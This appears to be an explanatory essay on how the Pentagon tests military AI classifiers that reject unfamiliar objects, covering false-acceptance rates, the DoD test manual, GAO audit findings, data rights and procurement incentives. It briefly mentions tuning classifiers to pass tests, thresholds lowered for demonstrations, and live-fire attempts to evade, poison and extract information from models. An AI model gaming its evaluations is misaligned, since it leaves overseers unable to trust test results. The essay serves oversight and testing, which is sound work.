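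A more modest requirement would limit the false-acceptance rate for each type of unfamiliar object and make the supplier report the highest rate. A system that rejects every image of nine types and accepts every image of the tenth has an average false-acceptance rate of 10%, even though it will attack the tenth type every time.

Each of these results applies to only one version of the classifier at one threshold. Maven changed about every five days during its deployment in Europe, and no army can arrange 299 fresh encounters that often. Testers can replay recorded images instead, which costs very little. But every reported result gives the developers a little information about the test images, and after dozens of versions they could tune the classifier to pass without seeing any of those images.

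### What the Pentagon's test guidance requires

The Pentagon divides testing into two stages. Developmental testing takes place while contractors are still building a system, and operational testing checks how well it works for its users in realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the earlier stage, and its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational and live-fire testing. According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon-sponsored information centre, manuals set out what programmes must do, and guidebooks give practitioners detailed advice on how to do it.

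The manual divides data into four sets. Developers train the model on one set, tune it on another, and share a third with the testers. The testers keep the fourth, the independent test set, to themselves. It must contain no examples from the other sets, represent operational conditions, and include out-of-distribution samples. It should also grow over time, which would help keep developers from tuning to a fixed set of images.

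This comes close to requiring a test on classes held out of training. But the stated purpose of the out-of-distribution samples is to show robustness to changing conditions, which concerns T-72s in snow more than bulldozers the system was never trained on. A tester could fill the set with snow-covered tanks and satisfy this wording without checking whether the system can reject an unfamiliar object.

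The manual requires test strategies to include metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall. It defines accuracy as the percentage of correct predictions, but doesn't specify whether "unknown" can be correct. Precision is the share of "T-72" labels that are right, so it falls when a bulldozer is mislabelled as a T-72, but how far it falls depends on how many bulldozers are in the test. Suppose a classifier labels 95 of 100 T-72s correctly and also labels 20% of bulldozers as T-72s. Its precision is 98% if the test includes 10 bulldozers and 83% if it includes 100. Programmes may add their own metrics, and a false-acceptance rate would avoid this problem. The manual's procedures set no maximum error rate and no number of trials.

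The rules for systems already in use are more specific. Every test strategy must include a plan to monitor changes in the design or environment that may require more testing. Testers must support tools such as automatic alerts, a way to disengage the system, and a return to an earlier version or a safer mode if it performs badly. The safer mode would be a default action for the whole system. Testers must also make it possible to detect data drift, a shift in the inputs over time, soon after it begins.

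Other provisions cover problems a rejection rule could have in the field. Testers must consider whether compressing a model to fit a smaller computer changes its performance, which matters for the rejection threshold. They must evaluate whether users can predict and interpret the system's behavior outside its expected range of performance. Live-fire testing must include attempts to evade the model, poison its data and extract information from it.

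The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature. It therefore does not seem to cover the chatbots on GenAI.mil or the language models inside Maven.

The Pentagon also funds free test software through its Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, or JATIC. One tool, DataEval, can flag images that look unlike a reference set and check whether a new batch has drifted. Analysts who know what is on the battlefield, rather than such a tool, should choose the unfamiliar images for a test, because the tool would tend to choose those that a similar rejection rule catches easily.

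### Fewer testers and shorter deadlines

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation issued the manual and oversees testing of the Pentagon's larger programmes. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports, citing GAO, that the office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. It had stayed between 237 and 266 in the preceding years.

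The staff cuts don't account for the whole drop. Some programmes had finished testing, been cancelled or been merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. The manual still applies to a programme that leaves the list, but its special procedures for central review and approval of test documents do not. That review would be a natural point for someone outside the programme to ask whether a classifier's test set contains any bulldozers.

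Hegseth's January 2026 strategy also calls for the latest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. That is ample time to run a few hundred images through a model, but very little time to collect and label unfamiliar images or to watch operators work with the model's answers. An armed force that prepared its test set in advance could meet the deadline and still learn something useful from the test.

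Every replacement would also need the whole test again, given how much the Vals AI results changed from one Claude Opus version to another.

### What the auditors counted

The clearest numbers on how the Pentagon checks its AI come from GAO's October 2026 audit. It examined Responsible AI, the department's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy, which includes a 2022 plan with 64 lines of effort. Military Times and EconoTimes report these findings:

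| Finding | Number | Date of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Filled posts in the Responsible AI Division | 3 of 10 | February 2026 |
| Unfinished efforts under the 2022 plan | 29 of 64 | April 2026 |
| Officials who did not know whether their system's outputs would be continuously monitored | 3 of 10 | Summer 2025 |
| Officials who said no requirements for their project matched the Responsible AI principles | 4 of 10 | Summer 2025 |
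| Officials whose offices had identified operational risks | 6 of 10 | Summer 2025 |

The other seven officials expected their systems to be monitored. Some of those who answered "don't know" may have had good reason, because Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told Eisner that some of the projects were at an early stage. But the test manual had been in force for at least six months by then, so an official in charge of a programme it covers should have been planning for monitoring. The officials answered before the January 2026 strategy, so their answers can't show whether its emphasis on speed has changed anything.

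Unlike the answers about the ten projects, which are not a representative sample, the figures on staff and unfinished efforts are complete counts.

The Responsible AI Division exists partly to build trust in systems through testing and monitoring. It has three people for 378 reported projects. The armed services and agencies do most of the work themselves, but they depend on the division for common methods. The department's Responsible AI Working Council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and officials at four organisations told GAO that collaboration could have helped with problems they had during that time. The AI office said it had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI.

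The Pentagon agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the division's staffing, but Eisner reports that it had done neither by 22 October. Officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the AI office was being restructured.

That restructuring began in August 2025, when the Pentagon moved the office from the deputy defence secretary to the under secretary for research and engineering. Some analysts warned that the change could sideline the department's AI work. Andrew Mapes, the office's acting principal deputy chief, replied in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change let the office move much more quickly. The office may now deliver AI faster, but the vacancies GAO counted are in a division that helps to check that AI.

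GAO had earlier recommended that the department set a timeline for identifying its AI workforce. The department partly agreed and planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026, but said it needed more money. Until it finishes labeling them, it will have trouble finding the people who could write a requirement like the example above.

In 2023, GAO found that the Pentagon had not yet issued the department-wide guidance it was planning on how to acquire AI, according to FEDweek.

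### Who owns the rejected images, and who pays

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 purchases at four federal agencies, including four purchases at the Pentagon. Officials at every agency reported trouble with data rights, contract terms, testing and price. All of these affect what happens to an input after a classifier rejects it.

Suppose an underwater vehicle rejects a sonar image of a new mine. The Navy recorded the image, a labelling company named the object, and the supplier retrained its classifier on the image. Under US purchasing rules, the government's rights can depend on who paid for development, and here the money may come from several sources. Unless the contract states who may use the image, the label and the retrained classifier, the Navy may be unable to pass them to a rival supplier, whose own classifier would then fail on the same mine.

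Maven officials held a two-day meeting on data rights but told GAO they still needed more training. The Federal Emergency Management Agency couldn't share the outputs of its damage-assessment software with state governments because it had not bought the right to. A navy could have the same problem when an ally asks for pictures of the new mine. Some officials advised putting ownership of data ahead of ownership of algorithms. This seems sensible for rejected inputs, which stay useful after the algorithm is replaced.

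How a supplier charges for retraining can affect how often it retrains. Under a fixed yearly fee, each new version costs the supplier money, so it has a reason to retrain rarely, while payment for each update gives it a reason to retrain often. For the XM30 programme, the Army received proposals for AI licences at about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. It rejected that price and is seeking cheaper terms. Officials at Project Linchpin, the Army's programme for AI infrastructure, told GAO that buyers often budget for training a model but overlook the cost of supporting it later. For a classifier that can reject inputs, those costs would include labelling the rejected images, resetting the threshold and repeating the test.

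Buyers need to keep the test set away from the supplier. The test manual requires this, and White House guidance from April 2025 recommends it for federal agencies generally, though that guidance exempts national security systems, which probably include most weapons. Suppliers can fairly object that they then can't check whether the test was sound. Balachandran's "unfamiliar" memos turned out to have been in the training data, and a supplier might catch a mistake like that when the testers miss it.

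The manual proposes using a "trusted agent" to help develop and maintain the test data. The agent could let the supplier inspect some of the images the model got wrong, then remove them from the test set. The test data is harder to keep secret when a commercial model runs on the supplier's computers, because every test image has to pass through them.

These terms are hard to include in some purchases. The emergency agency bought one AI planning tool through an existing contract to meet a deadline, so it couldn't require the vendor to test the tool after the award. The Pentagon often uses "other transaction agreements", which are mostly exempt from the ordinary purchasing rules. In July 2025 it signed four of them with leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. Such agreements can attract firms that avoid government work, but they don't always contain the standard protections, so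 any clause on rejected data or test access has to be negotiated.

### Why few rejections help to sell a system

Accuracy, the most common measure, favors suppliers whose classifiers reject few inputs. In an example with invented figures, two companies offer the same classifier, which names 95% of familiar objects correctly, but the second company adds a threshold that rejects 80% of unfamiliar objects and 5% of familiar ones. The test has 1,000 inputs, 20 of them unfamiliar. The threshold rejects 49 familiar objects, 15 of which the classifier would have named wrongly.

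| Out of 1,000 inputs | Never rejects | Can reject |
|---|---|---|
| Named correctly | 931 | 897 |
| Named wrongly | 69 | 38 |
| Familiar objects rejected | 0 | 49 |
| Unfamiliar objects rejected | 0 | 16 |
| Accuracy, counting the 16 as correct | 93.1% | 91.3% |
| Total loss, if a wrong name counts as 1 and a rejection as 0.1 | 69 | 44.5 |

The system that never rejects an input wins on accuracy, even though the test gives its rival credit for rejecting unfamiliar objects. If the buyer adds up losses instead, as in Chow's rule, the system that can reject wins unless a rejection is nearly half as bad as a wrong name. With 300 unfamiliar inputs instead of 20, it would also win on accuracy, by about 88% to 67%. A buyer who tests mostly on familiar objects and ranks bids by accuracy will therefore tend to choose the wrong system for a new theatre.

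Demonstrations probably have a similar effect, because a system looks more capable when it names every object than when it marks several "unknown". The same company could be tempted to lower the threshold before a demonstration and raise it afterwards. The buyer can prevent this by controlling the threshold and recording its value with every result.

Some suppliers may have the opposite incentive. A company paid for each image it labels gains from each rejection, and a company that charges for each retraining may too. This is one reason to set limits on both kinds of error.

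### The case for speed

The usual buying process is slow enough to be a danger in itself, because most targets would be unfamiliar to a drone classifier that took five years to arrive. In its July 2026 assessment of weapon programmes, GAO put the average time for the Pentagon's major programmes to deliver a capability at more than 12 years, and expected it to rise. Officials at Project Linchpin told GAO that the traditional pattern of five years of development followed by maintenance doesn't suit AI.

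Early fielding also gives an army real unfamiliar inputs, which no test range can supply. The army benefits only if the system rejects and stores these inputs and the contract lets the army use them.

But the Pentagon's fast-track route, for programmes that should take no more than five years, has not always delivered quickly. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technologies, which delayed delivery. It recommended that such programmes start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and the department agreed. Judging by the published experiments, the technology for rejecting unfamiliar objects is still immature. An army could field the classifier early with a person checking every label, and delay unsupervised use until the rejection rule has passed its own test.

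Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI and operationally effective AI should be considered the same thing. On that view, the time spent on testing is part of delivering a system that works.

Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told GAO that the Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements, in order to get new capabilities as quickly as possible. They later found that without clear requirements in the contracts, they couldn't hold vendors to their weekly deliveries. They are now adding metrics and performance requirements for the models before they award the next contracts. These requirements could include a limit on false acceptance.
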